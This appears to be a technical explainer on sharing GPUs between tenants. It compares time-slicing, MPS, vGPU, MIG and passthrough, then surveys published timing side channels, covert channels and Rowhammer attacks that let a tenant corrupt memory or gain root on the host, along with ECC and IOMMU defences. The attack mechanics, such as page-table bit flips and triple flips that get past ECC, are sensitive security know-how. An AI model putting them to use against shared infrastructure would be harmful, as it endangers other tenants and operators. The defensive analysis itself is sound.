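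AMD GPUs and NVIDIA's vGPU software both use SR-IOV, which Red Hat rates above MIG for separation at the driver level. SR-IOV governs only how VMs reach the device, so an auditor cannot tell from its use alone whether two virtual devices have separate chiplets or take turns on the same ones.

### Five jobs on one 80 GB GPU

Suppose an operator wants to run five jobs on an H100 with 80 GB of memory and 132 compute units. The figures are invented.

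| Job | Memory needed | Compute units it keeps busy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 34 GB | 40% |
| Search model | 8 GB | 12% |
| Speech model | 9 GB | 10% |
| Image classifier | 6 GB | 8% |
| Research notebook | 4 GB | 5% |
| **Total** | **61 GB** | **75%** |

To keep the comparison simple, we assume that all five jobs are always busy, memory bandwidth is never the limit, and the driver uses no memory.

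**Time-slicing.** All five jobs fit in memory, and any job can use the remaining 19 GB. If the turns are equally long, each job gets the GPU a fifth of the time, so it runs at about a fifth of its normal speed. On average, only 75% ÷ 5 = 15% of the compute units are busy. Real services often wait for requests and need no turn while idle, so the slowdown would usually be smaller.

Under MPS, all five jobs run at once at full speed and keep 75% of the compute units busy. With static partitions, the operator has to round each job's share up to a multiple of eight compute units. The chat model needs 53 units and gets 56. The search model, speech model and classifier get 16 each, and the notebook gets 8. The total is 112 units, which leaves 20 for another job.

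**vGPU.** If all virtual GPUs must be the same size, each must be 40 GB to fit the chat model. Only two fit on a GPU, so the five jobs need three GPUs. With mixed sizes, the operator can use one virtual GPU of 40 GB and four of 10 GB. Denneman (2026) explains in *How VSphere GPU Modes and Assignment Policies Determine Host Level Placement* that these sizes fit together without gaps. The jobs then fit on one GPU, but 19 GB of the memory in their shares is unused and unavailable to other jobs. The VMs take turns on the GPU, so the speeds are about the same as under time-slicing.

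With MIG, the chat model gets a 3g.40gb instance and the other four jobs get a 1g.10gb instance each. This uses all eight memory slices (4 + 4 × 1) and all seven compute slices (3 + 4 × 1). The jobs run side by side at full speed, but 19 GB of memory and a quarter of the compute units are left unused. A sixth job cannot start, even if it needs only 2 GB.

**Passthrough.** The jobs need five GPUs with 400 GB of memory between them, of which 339 GB goes unused.

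| Option | GPUs needed | Memory no other job can use | Average share of compute units busy | Speed of each job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | 1 | None | 15% | About a fifth |
| MPS | 1 | None | 75% | Full |
| vGPU, mixed sizes | 1 | 19 GB | 15% | About a fifth |
| MIG | 1 | 19 GB | 75% | Full |
| Passthrough | 5 | 339 GB | 15% | Full |

MPS looks best in this table, but the table leaves out isolation. MIG matches MPS's speed and gives each job its own hardware, with 19 GB less memory and less room for growth. The assumption about memory bandwidth favors MIG somewhat, because a chat model often needs a lot of bandwidth and a 3g.40gb instance has only half of the GPU's.

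The lack of room for growth becomes a problem if the notebook's owner loads a larger model and needs 12 GB instead of 4. The five jobs would then need 69 GB, which still fits on the 80 GB GPU under time-slicing or MPS. Under MIG, the notebook would need a 1g.20gb instance, and the layout would take nine memory slices when the GPU has eight. Under vGPU, the smallest sizes that hold the five jobs add up to 82 GB. In both cases, the operator would need a second GPU.

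The operator could also combine MIG and MPS, because MPS works inside a MIG instance. The chat model could run alone in a 3g.40gb instance while the other four jobs share a 4g.40gb instance through MPS. Those four need 35 GB and 35% of the compute units, and the instance offers 40 GB and 57%. The chat model keeps its own hardware, but a bug in the notebook could stop the three production models that share its instance. That risk may be acceptable if all four jobs belong to one team, but it would be too high if the notebook belonged to another customer.

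### What stays shared

In the table below, "in turns" means that tenants use a component one at a time, and traces of one tenant's activity may remain when the next tenant uses it. The vGPU column covers ordinary, time-sliced vGPUs.

| Component | Time-slicing | MPS | vGPU | MIG | Passthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU context | Separate | Shared | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Compute units | In turns | Shared, unless statically partitioned | In turns | Separate | Separate |
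| GPU memory capacity | Common pool | Common pool with optional caps | Fixed shares | Fixed shares | Separate |
| L2 cache | In turns | Shared | In turns | Separate | Separate |
| GPU memory bandwidth | In turns | Shared | In turns | Separate | Separate |
| GPU firmware | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| GPU driver | Shared | Shared | Separate in each VM, with a shared manager on the host | Shared, unless combined with vGPU | Separate |
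| PCIe connection to the CPU | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Separate, up to any common switch |
| Host memory controller | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared if the GPUs are attached to the same CPU |

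## What a tenant can learn about its neighbour on the same GPU

Researchers have measured timing leaks between tenants under time-slicing, vGPU and MIG. A tenant can use these leaks to learn what kind of work a neighbour is doing and how long it takes, but the attacks did not recover a model's weights or the text of a conversation. Two cooperating programs can also use the leaks to send data to each other, and some of these covert channels can carry a key in a fraction of a second.

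### When tenants take turns

Under time-slicing, an attacker can measure how long each of its neighbour's turns on the GPU lasts. Kim and colleagues tested three consumer GPUs and found that a turn lasted at most about 2.1 milliseconds on all three. A program that runs out of work before then gives up the GPU early, so the lengths of its turns follow its pattern of work. To measure a turn, the attacker times an empty loop that needs 2.5 milliseconds of GPU time. If the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds in total, switching and measuring account for roughly 0.2 of the extra 0.7 milliseconds, and the neighbour's turn for the other 0.5 or so.

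The attacker and victim need to share only the GPU's scheduler, so dividing the cache would not help. To build their classifier, Kim and colleagues recorded 100 training passes for each of the 20 candidate models. The classifier's average F1 was 94.8% when the victim later trained on the same images and 94.0% when it trained on different ones. The turn lengths therefore seem to depend much more on the model's design than on its data.

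Other programs running on the GPU make the attack less accurate. With one to three of them running on an RTX 4090, the average F1 was 85.9% when the attacker had profiled the candidate models with the same number of programs running, and 67.7% when the number had changed. The worst combination scored 50.2%, which still gives the attacker useful information, since random guessing among 20 models would be right 5% of the time.

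MPS hides compute jobs from this attack because its clients share one time slice. Graphics work stays outside the shared context and still gets separate time slices. Kim and colleagues tried to identify which of 200 websites a Chrome user was opening, and were right 93.6% of the time with MPS on and 92.1% with it off.

Virtual machines under vGPU also take turns, and each one leaves traces in the last-level TLB, which stores recent address translations for the whole GPU. On the A10, this TLB has 256 sets of eight entries. Jin and colleagues had an attacking VM fill the sets with its own entries, wait for the victim's turn, and then time its memory accesses to estimate how many entries the victim had displaced in each set. Knowing only whether the victim had used a set would reveal little, because a busy graphics program touches nearly all the sets in one turn. The attacker's work takes about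 a tenth of a millisecond per turn, and the shortest turn they recorded lasted about one millisecond.

In one test, the victim opened 100 popular websites in the Edge browser on a Windows virtual desktop. A classifier trained on data from a separate VM identified the site 91% of the time on average. It was always right for 44 of the sites, but only 45% of the time for two others. In another test, the attacker worked out which of six hiding places an opponent was using in the video game Counter-Strike 2. This worked on all four maps, but the test was small, with only one hiding place in use on each map.

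Jin and colleagues assumed that the attacker was already on the victim's GPU and had profiled the right browser. They recorded TLB activity on Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud and found little background noise, but they ran both attacks on their own server. Neither attack targeted an AI model, so it is unclear how well this method would distinguish between language models.

### What crosses MIG partitions

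MIG instances do not take turns on the GPU, and MIG also stops the usual kind of cache attack. Gu and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that a program in one instance cannot push another instance's data out of the L2 cache. Most of the leaks researchers have found come from parts of the GPU that MIG does not divide.

**The TLB.** On Ampere GPUs such as the A100, all MIG instances share one last-level TLB. Researchers reported this in 2023 and used it to build a covert channel. According to Gu and colleagues, the TLB could also reveal which image-recognition model a neighbour was using, but only while the neighbour was loading it. NVIDIA says it has mitigated the side channel on Hopper. Operators who still offer A100 partitions should assume the channel is open on them.

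**The PCIe connection.** *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes covert and side channels that bypass MIG without administrator rights. Gu and colleagues explain that such attacks create and detect competition for the PCIe bus, so the victim must move a lot of data between the CPU and GPU. The published attacks assume that the victim is training a model or that its model is too large for GPU memory. A trained model that fits in GPU memory barely uses PCIe while it answers requests. Other devices on the bus also add noise to the attacker's measurements.

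Miao and colleagues also found a leak in the GPU's video decoder. Jin and colleagues report that an attack using the leak identified 40 websites with 89.2% accuracy in a test without virtual machines.

The interference that Gu and colleagues found on the H100 comes from memory barriers, commands that keep memory operations in order. A barrier in one instance also affects the cache slices of other instances, slowing a certain kind of read there by about 0.7%. Every kernel launch on a Hopper GPU triggers a barrier, and language models launch many kernels. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, launched about 19,000 while answering a single prompt.

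An attacker can track when these launches happen by timing its own reads. Gu and colleagues used three-second traces to tell 20 language models apart, with an average F1 of 94.3%. They could also estimate the length of an answer. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, using a few long kernels, and then writes its answer one token (about three-quarters of an English word) at a time, using many short ones. The duration of the second stage shows how many tokens the model wrote. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, the estimate was exactly right 97.4% of the time. Estimating prompt length is harder, and Gu and colleagues call it very difficult for Llama 3.2 1B, which processes prompts very quickly.

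The length attack assumes that the attacker knows the model and that the server answers one request at a time (a batch size of one). If the server processes several requests together, the attacker may see when each answer ends but cannot reliably match answers to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that a batch size of one is common on MIG because people use small partitions for lightly loaded services. That is plausible for a private assistant, but a busy public service would normally use larger batches.

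The results were the same on an H200. On two Ampere GPUs, the A30 and A100, kernel launches do not trigger barriers, so the eavesdropping fails. The A100 is therefore safer than the H100 against this attack, though it is less safe against the TLB attack. Cooperating programs can still signal to each other on both Ampere GPUs.

**Page migration on the GH200.** NVIDIA's GH200 joins an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module, and the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters track how often the GPU reads each region of that memory. After 256 reads, by default, the driver moves the data into GPU memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that all MIG instances share one pool of counters, so one tenant can push out the counters that another is using. The instances also share the driver, so an attacker's own data takes longer to move when a neighbour keeps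 the driver busy.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to tell 20 language models apart with an F1 of 93.7%. They also trained a classifier on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on one rented from Lambda, a cloud company, where it was right 72% of the time. Although this test used a different classifier, the lower score suggests that an attacker should profile the candidates on the victim's own platform.

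The attack's estimates of combined prompt and answer length were off by 4.6 tokens on average, but the test used only 20 prompts to one small model, Gemma 3 1B, with a batch size of one. The attack recognises the end of an answer by the pattern of activity as the victim's program shuts down, but a model server normally keeps running between requests. Gemma took about 39 seconds to write 128 tokens. A production server would run such a small model much faster, which would leave the attacker less time to measure each token.

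The delays can also reveal what a tenant is running when it is not using the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified, with an F1 score of up to 89%, which of 25 standard CPU benchmarks a tenant was running.

**Page faults.** A page fault occurs when a program needs data that is not in the expected memory, and the driver must intervene. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite *MIGraine*, by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida (2026), which demonstrates leaks through page faults between MIG instances, even when each instance belongs to a separate vGPU. These leaks occur even though MIG-backed vGPU gives each VM its own driver instead of a shared one.

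This kind of attack should have little to measure if the victim causes few page faults, as is probably true of a model that stays entirely in GPU memory. Jin and colleagues found that unified virtual memory, a feature that relies on handling page faults, did not work on the time-sliced vGPUs they tried at Azure, Vultr and Alibaba Cloud. Operators using MIG-backed vGPU may want to check whether the feature is on.

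### What an eavesdropper gains

Gu and colleagues give several reasons why a model's identity matters. It can reveal what a tenant is working on, and it lets an attacker choose inputs that exploit that model's known weaknesses. Some services also send different kinds of question to different models, so the choice of model reveals something about the question. Prompt and answer lengths can also hint at the task, since summarization tasks usually have long prompts and short answers.

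The high scores depend on every neighbour running a model from a fixed list. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker examines 1,000 neighbours and only 100 of them run one of the 20 models on the list. A classifier that recognises 94% of those will identify 94 correctly. It must also choose one of the 20 models for each of the other 900 neighbours, and will be wrong each time, so only about 9% of its answers will be correct. An attacker could set the classifier to reject unfamiliar patterns, but the published scores do not measure how well that would work.

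The closed list also protects secret models. An attacker must run a model to profile it, so a developer's unreleased model cannot be on the list unless someone has stolen it. The attacker might still learn that an unreleased model resembles a known design. In Kim and colleagues' tests, for example, adding two layers to an image-recognition model produced a visibly longer pattern.

Virtual desktops are more exposed to these attacks than most AI workloads because people use them to browse the web. Anyone can profile public websites, and the name of a site may reveal a user's illness or political views.

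An attacker also has to land on the target's GPU. In the earlier cluster of 5,600 MIG partitions, with seven on each GPU, six of the other 5,599 partitions share the target's GPU. If the scheduler places jobs at random, each of the attacker's jobs has about a 0.1% chance of landing on one of those six. The attacker would need about 930 jobs on average, and 500 jobs would give about a 41% chance of at least one success. An attacker could afford this if jobs are cheap and nobody limits how many a customer can start. The attacker would also need some way to recognise the target.

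### How fast cooperating programs can send data

Covert channels avoid many of these difficulties, since they need no list of candidates and do not depend on the victim's batch size.

Some papers report a covert channel's raw speed, while others subtract the effect of errors. Gu and colleagues use channel capacity, the highest rate at which data could get through reliably:

C = R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

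R is the raw rate in bits per second, e is the share of bits that arrive wrong, and H(e) is the fraction of capacity lost to errors. H(e) is 0 when every bit arrives correctly and 1 when half of them are wrong, because the receiver then does no better than guessing.

The memory-barrier channel on the H100 has a capacity of 1,570 bits per second. The counter channel on the GH200 sends 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, so H(e) is about 0.11 and the capacity is roughly 7,500 bits per second. The formula is only approximate here because the error rate also counts missing and extra bits. The table compares both channels with the host-memory channel that Song and colleagues built between separate GPUs.

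| Channel | Approximate capacity, bits per second | 256-bit key | 1,000 characters of code | 100 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory, separate GPUs | 20 | 13 seconds | 7 minutes | 1,270 years |
| Memory barriers, H100 with MIG | 1,570 | 0.2 seconds | 5 seconds | 16 years |
| Migration counters, GH200 with MIG | 7,500 | 0.03 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 years |

Using two groups of counters raises the GH200's raw rate to 15,500 bits per second with about 5% errors, or roughly 11,000 after correction. At that rate, transferring 100 GB would still take more than two years. Links between GPUs can leak faster. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) reports 70,590 bits per second over NVLink with 4.78% errors.

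Busy neighbours slow these channels but do not necessarily stop them. When Gu and colleagues added two workloads that each launched 3,000 kernels a second, the barrier channel's capacity fell by about half, to 770 bits per second. A second channel, which uses migration delays in the GH200's driver, is less dependable. It reached 8,100 bits per second but delivered its message in only about half of the runs.

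A sandbox that runs untrusted code without a network connection should not have a MIG partition on the same GPU as an outside customer.

### NVIDIA's replies

NVIDIA acknowledged Kim and colleagues' findings but said that such side-channel attacks are hard to eliminate without a large loss of performance. It advised users with highly sensitive work to adopt isolation features such as MIG and confidential computing. According to Kim and colleagues, MIG stops an attacker in another instance from observing the victim's turns. But tenants who follow this advice on an H100 are then exposed to the barrier attack.

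NVIDIA decided that the vGPU leak was not a bug, but told Jin and colleagues that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better.

NVIDIA gave Gu and colleagues no details of any plan to fix the barrier leak on Hopper. It said Blackwell's stronger MIG isolation makes the attacker's signal harder to separate from noise. That should make the attack harder, but an attacker could still detect a weaker signal by measuring for longer. Updating the driver is unlikely to help on older GPUs. Gu and colleagues got the same results with several drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025. They also reported the problem to AMD, which planned to publish a brief advising customers to follow its existing guidance on side channels.

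NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider their GH200 findings a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack does not require tenants to share NVLink, because the contention arises in the counters and the driver.

They are right about NVLink, because the experiments worked between MIG instances on a single GH200. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is stronger, at least for eavesdropping. The conference's reviewers likewise wrote that recovering a model's inputs or outputs would have strengthened the paper. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say the counters could also reveal how many times a victim accessed a region of memory, to within 5%, if the attacker's data lies in the same region. That would be more precise, but still far from revealing text. However, coarseness doesn't stop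 the covert channel from sending an exact copy of a key in a fraction of a second.

None of the replies includes a commitment to fix GPUs already in use. When deciding who may share that hardware, an operator should therefore assume that each leak will persist.

### Choosing a defence

The researchers propose different remedies for each leak, and many of them depend on NVIDIA.

| Leak | What an operator or tenant can do | What NVIDIA could change |
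|---|---|---|
| Turn lengths under time-slicing | Give every tenant turns of equal length, or use MIG | Restrict access to precise timers |
| TLB under vGPU | Add random memory accesses, or watch for unusual TLB misses | Clear the TLB after every turn, or divide it |
| Memory barriers under MIG | Launch fewer kernels, or add extra barriers | Keep each barrier's effects inside its own instance |
| Counters and driver on the GH200 | Give one tenant the whole module | Divide the counters, and isolate each instance's use of the driver |

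Dividing the remaining shared parts is the most thorough remedy short of ending the sharing, but it usually requires new hardware. Clearing the TLB after each VM's turn could work on existing GPUs if NVIDIA added it to the vGPU software. Each VM would then have to rebuild its translations every turn, and Jin and colleagues doubt this would be fast enough for production.

Equal turns are easier to arrange. vGPU already offers equal-share and fixed-share scheduling, and Jin and colleagues found that both produce very steady turns. That should hide the variation that Kim and colleagues exploit, although they did not test vGPU. The measurements on Azure and Vultr indicate that both clouds use best-effort scheduling instead. Equal turns would not fix the TLB leak, because a victim's entries stay in the TLB regardless of how long its turn was.

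A tenant can hide its kernel launches by issuing extra barriers as noise, but these slow memory operations much more in its own instance than in neighbouring ones, so it may lose more performance than the attacker. A tenant with two MIG instances could produce the noise in one and do its real work in the other, but it would have to pay for both. Tests with busy neighbours also showed that noise from a cooperative tenant cannot be relied on to stop a covert channel.

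Launching fewer, longer kernels gives an eavesdropper less to measure and may also speed up the program. But much AI software depends on closed NVIDIA libraries that use short kernels, so merging those kernels takes a lot of engineering. Larger batches are often easier to adopt and make it harder to link an answer's length to a particular prompt, although the attacker may still recognise the model. Neither measure stops a malicious program from signalling to an accomplice.

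Detection is difficult because the attacks can look like light, ordinary use. Existing tools monitor hardware counters for heavy competition over caches and other shared parts, but Kim and colleagues' empty loop causes almost none. Repeated launches of the same tiny kernel might be a better clue. MIG makes detection harder because each instance has its own performance counters, so a tool in one instance cannot observe what an attacker is doing in another. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest monitoring all the instances from the host, but this is only a proposal so far.

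Giving each tenant a dedicated GPU prevents all the leaks described here that depend on sharing a chip, with no separate fix for each. Leaks between GPUs remain possible, and this approach is expensive, since the five small jobs in the earlier example needed five GPUs instead of one.

That cost is easiest to justify for workloads with a very high harm level, and for untrusted code that can reach secrets but not the network. Many other tenants have less to lose. For example, a company that serves a well-known open model may already name the model on its website. If its server handles many requests at once, a neighbour can learn little about any one request.

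## Memory corruption by a neighbour through Rowhammer

Rowhammer lets a tenant change GPU memory that it has no permission to access. This threatens even neighbours with little confidential data, because it can make their results wrong. In 2026, researchers also used Rowhammer to read other tenants' memory and take over the host. Every GPU on which they succeeded uses GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation cards. They caused no bit flips on the GPUs they tested that use HBM, the stacked memory in the A100, H100 and other large data-centre GPUs.

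### Why repeated access flips bits

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge slowly leaks, so the memory chip refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. To read anything in a row, the chip has to open the whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes their cells leak faster. If a program opens one row many thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge for its bit to flip.

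*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied four cards and found that their weakest cells flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 openings. The threshold has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites figures for ordinary computer memory that drop from about 139,000 openings in DDR3 to 4,800 in the later LPDDR4.

The GPU's memory management unit cannot prevent Rowhammer attacks, because it only checks which addresses a program uses and the attacker reads only its own data. Those reads corrupt data in an adjacent row of memory.

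Memory chips have a built-in defence that detects rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes the neighbouring rows early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also open many harmless decoy rows to draw tracking away from the damaging ones. The first GPU attacks mostly opened decoys. GPUThor opened the damaging rows up to 6.6 times as often without triggering the defence, which is why it produced so many more bit flips.

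### Why a flip in a page table does more harm

A page table records where each page of a program's virtual memory is in physical memory. NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in the same memory as users' data, so Rowhammer can corrupt them.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to physical page 5, which is 0101 in binary. If the first bit flips, the entry reads 1101 and points to page 13. The next time the attacker's program uses the address mapped by that entry, it gets whatever is in page 13. The memory management unit allows this because it uses the table's entries without checking whether they are correct.

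A bit flip in ordinary data damages one value, but a flip in a page table can give the attacker access to a page that belongs to someone else. The most useful page to gain is one that holds another of the attacker's own page tables, because the attacker can then edit that table like ordinary data and point it at any page on the GPU without further hammering. Each page table entry also has a field that specifies whether the page is in GPU or host memory, so the attacker can try to reach the host in the same way.

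NVIDIA's driver at first keeps page tables away from user data, but *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) found that once the first page-table region is full, the driver takes more space from the pool that also holds user data. An attacker can influence which part of the pool the driver takes, and so get a page table placed on a weak cell.

### From wrong answers to control of the host

The 2025 GPUHammer attack ruined the accuracy of five image-recognition models with very few bit flips. Lin and colleagues found eight on one A6000, in four banks (separately operated blocks of memory rows). Their attacker shared the GPU with the victim through time-slicing and could damage the victim's model but not read it.

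Three papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026 described attacks on page tables instead. All the attacks started from an ordinary user's GPU program and relied on bit flips that ECC would have corrected.

In GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues hammered the rows on both sides of the target in several banks at once, which caused an average of 129 bit flips per bank. They used a flip in a page table to read and write all of the GPU's memory and then all of the host's.

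In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues corrupted the page directory, which lists where the page tables are. They reached the same memory and obtained root (full administrator) access. They found over 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

Both attacks reach host memory only if the IOMMU is off. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, so an operator who has never checked the setting may well be exposed.

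GPUBreach obtained root with the IOMMU on and working correctly. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the driver's memory on the host, because the GPU and driver exchange data there, and the driver trusts that data. By corrupting the data, the attack exploited a weakness in the driver and made the driver write out of bounds in the operating system's kernel.

The IOMMU also doesn't protect other tenants' data on the GPU itself. In tests with processes taking turns on one A6000, Lin and colleagues stole secret keys from a victim using NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library. They also read a language model's weights, which none of the timing attacks between tenants did. In another test, they changed a single branch instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's maths library in GPU memory. Accuracy fell from as high as 80% to zero, and a tenant could not have detected the change by checking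 the model's weights.

| Attack | What the attacker reached | Host takeover with IOMMU on? | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A neighbour's data, to damage it | Not attempted | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | All GPU and host memory | No | Yes |
| GeForge | All GPU and host memory, and root | No | Yes |
| GPUBreach | All GPU memory, and root on the host | Yes | Yes |
| GPUThor | Root on the host | Yes, with a triple flip | No |

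### How two or three flips get past ECC

The ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but no more. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a memory chip stores each bit as four copies, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111, and reads the bit back as the majority value.

| Flips | Pattern read back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0100 | Corrected to 0000 |
| 2 | 0110 | A tie, so the chip reports an error it cannot repair |
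| 3 | 0111 | "Corrected" to 1111, which is wrong, with no error reported |

With three flips, ECC makes things worse by flipping the fourth bit too. Real codes need far less extra memory but have the same limits. NVIDIA does not publish its code, but Lin and colleagues infer from their tests that it uses one byte of ECC for each 16-byte word of data. In theory, detecting every double flip in a word of that size takes nine extra bits, one more than a byte holds. If the inference is right, some double flips could also go undetected.

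ECC was a good defence against GPUHammer because two flips almost never landed in the same word. If n flips fall at random among W words, they form about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1/W chance of sharing a word. The expected number of double flips is therefore about

n² / 2W

The four banks tested on the A6000 contain about 33.6 million words. With GPUHammer's eight flips, the formula gives roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a double flip. But ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double flips, and GPUThor produced thousands of times as many flips as GPUHammer.

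With ECC off, GPUThor's rates ranged from about 72,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000 to 377,000 on the A5000. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks on each card, for 24 hours per bank. The formula comes close to the number of double flips they found on every card, so chance alone explains most of them:

| Card | Flips in four banks | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
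| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 265 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |

The A5000 also had two triple flips.

### What GPUThor did with ECC on

Lin and colleagues tested GPUThor against working error correction (ECC) only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the A4000, A4500 and A5000 did not let customers turn ECC on. Those three cards had enough double flips to suggest that ECC would fail on them too, but nobody has shown a takeover there. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* went beyond this evidence when it reported that the attack gains root on all four cards with ECC enabled.

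On the A6000, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple bit flip that it miscorrected without raising an alarm.

Even detected errors do harm, because each one kills every program on the GPU and forces a reset. The attacker could cause about one an hour. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud GPUs found, the server would be down for about five and a half hours a day. Each error also makes the GPU retire a row of memory and switch to a spare. A bank has eight spares, and the ninth error marks the card as defective. The attack reached that point in less than 18 hours. After that, faulty rows stay in use and their errors become repeatable, which makes a takeover easier to prepare. An operator should therefore stop sharing a card once it has run out of spares.

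Lin and colleagues found two ways to take over the host:

- **With the triple flip**, ECC reported a successful correction and the attacker's program carried on. They used the corrupted page table to get root as in GPUBreach, with the IOMMU on.
- **With a double flip**, the GPU notices the error but keeps running for about 10 milliseconds. The corrupted page table works during that time, and the attack needs less than one millisecond of it. This worked only with the IOMMU off, and 26 of the 94 errors were in suitable places.

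ECC still greatly slowed the attack. On the same A6000 with ECC off, finding a usable flip and taking control of the page tables together took 1.1 minutes. With ECC on, the search for usable flips took about four days, although the final stage took under two minutes. The attacker can still detect weak cells during that search because a program takes measurably longer to finish when the GPU has corrected an error.

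The attacker in the ECC tests had the GPU to itself, which made the placement of data in memory predictable. A busy neighbour might make the attack harder. But giving each container its own GPU would not contain this attack, because an attacker who becomes root on the host can reach the other tenants on that server.

### Which cards flipped and which did not

| Memory | Flips found | Tested without flips |
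|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and 3060 | A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 Mobile, and the Ada generation of workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| GDDR7 | None | Card models not listed here |
| HBM | None | A30, A100 |

Most of the negative results come from GPUThor, which hammered 1 GB of memory on each of these other cards. The GDDR7 result comes from the Tom's Hardware article *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, and the A100 result comes from Lin and colleagues' work on GPUHammer.

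The samples are small because GPU memory is soldered to the card, so testing another set of chips means buying or renting another GPU. GPUHammer and GPUBreach each demonstrated their attacks on a single A6000, and GPUThor used one card of each vulnerable model. GDDRHammer is the largest study, with 25 cards. Nearly all of its A6000s were vulnerable, so the first A6000 result was not peculiar to one card.

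An operator cannot tell from its GPU chip whether a card is vulnerable either. Bits flipped on the A6000 but not on the A10, although both use the same chip design. The difference may lie in the memory chips or their built-in defences. If so, two cards of the same model with memory from different suppliers could behave differently.

*GPU Memory Exploits*, by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, suggests that the A100 and H100 escape Rowhammer attacks because ECC inside their memory chips probably hides single bit flips. This explanation is more convincing for the H100 than for the A100, because GPUThor's paper mentions on-chip ECC only for HBM3 and later memory, and the A100's memory is older.

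The A100 can limit the effects of a detected error to the program that triggered it, which should make it harder for a neighbour to crash everyone else's programs. But its ECC has the same basic limits as the A6000's. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues expect that a triple flip would still allow a takeover if someone could first produce flips on an A100. Laboratory tests on separate HBM2 chips have produced flips after about 20,000 row openings, so HBM is not inherently immune.

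### What NVIDIA advises

NVIDIA published its first notice on 9 July 2025, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025), a post to an academic computing mailing list. In it, NVIDIA acknowledged the GPUHammer attack on an A6000 without system-level ECC, which operators can switch on or off. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA told customers to make sure this ECC was on across its workstation and data-centre GPUs, from Volta to Blackwell. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that also have ECC inside the memory chips use it automatically.

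GPUThor made that advice inadequate. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about it in April 2026, and NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), which runs a shared pool of computers for researchers, passed on its recommendations:

- Turn on system-level ECC wherever the GPU supports it.
- Turn on the IOMMU and verify that it is working.
- Use data-centre products where security matters most.
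- Watch for ECC errors, unexpected resets and retired memory rows.
- Review how tenants share GPUs.

OSG adds that ECC is not a complete defence by itself and that a driver update alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA also said that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. On the A6000 that Lin and colleagues tested, the IOMMU would have substantially limited the route but not blocked it completely. It would have stopped 26 of the 27 usable errors, but the remaining one, a triple flip, was enough to get root.

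NVIDIA says it knows of no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e cards (CyberInsider, 2026), which agrees with the researchers' results. The larger-memory version of the A100 uses HBM2e.

### Weighing the defences

ECC and the IOMMU cover different attacks, so an operator needs both.

| | IOMMU off | IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|
| **ECC off** | Any single flip in the right place can lead to root | A single flip still can, through the driver |
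| **ECC on** | A double or triple flip can lead to root | Only a triple flip has led to root |

**ECC** is the more important of the two on a shared GPU, because it also protects tenants from each other. On an A6000 it takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB, and reduces speed by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two providers that offered the A4000 or A6000 with ECC off by default, and some clouds let a customer's virtual machine turn it off. An operator should therefore check the setting whenever a card passes to a new tenant.

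Limiting how long a tenant can keep one card would interrupt the four-day search for usable bit flips, but might not stop it, because an attacker could save its progress and resume when it next gets the same card.

**The IOMMU** stops GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor's double-flip route from reaching the host. Enabling it is usually a matter of configuration, so there is little reason to leave it off on a shared server. However, it protects only host memory, so with ECC off, a tenant can still read and change everything its neighbours have on the GPU.

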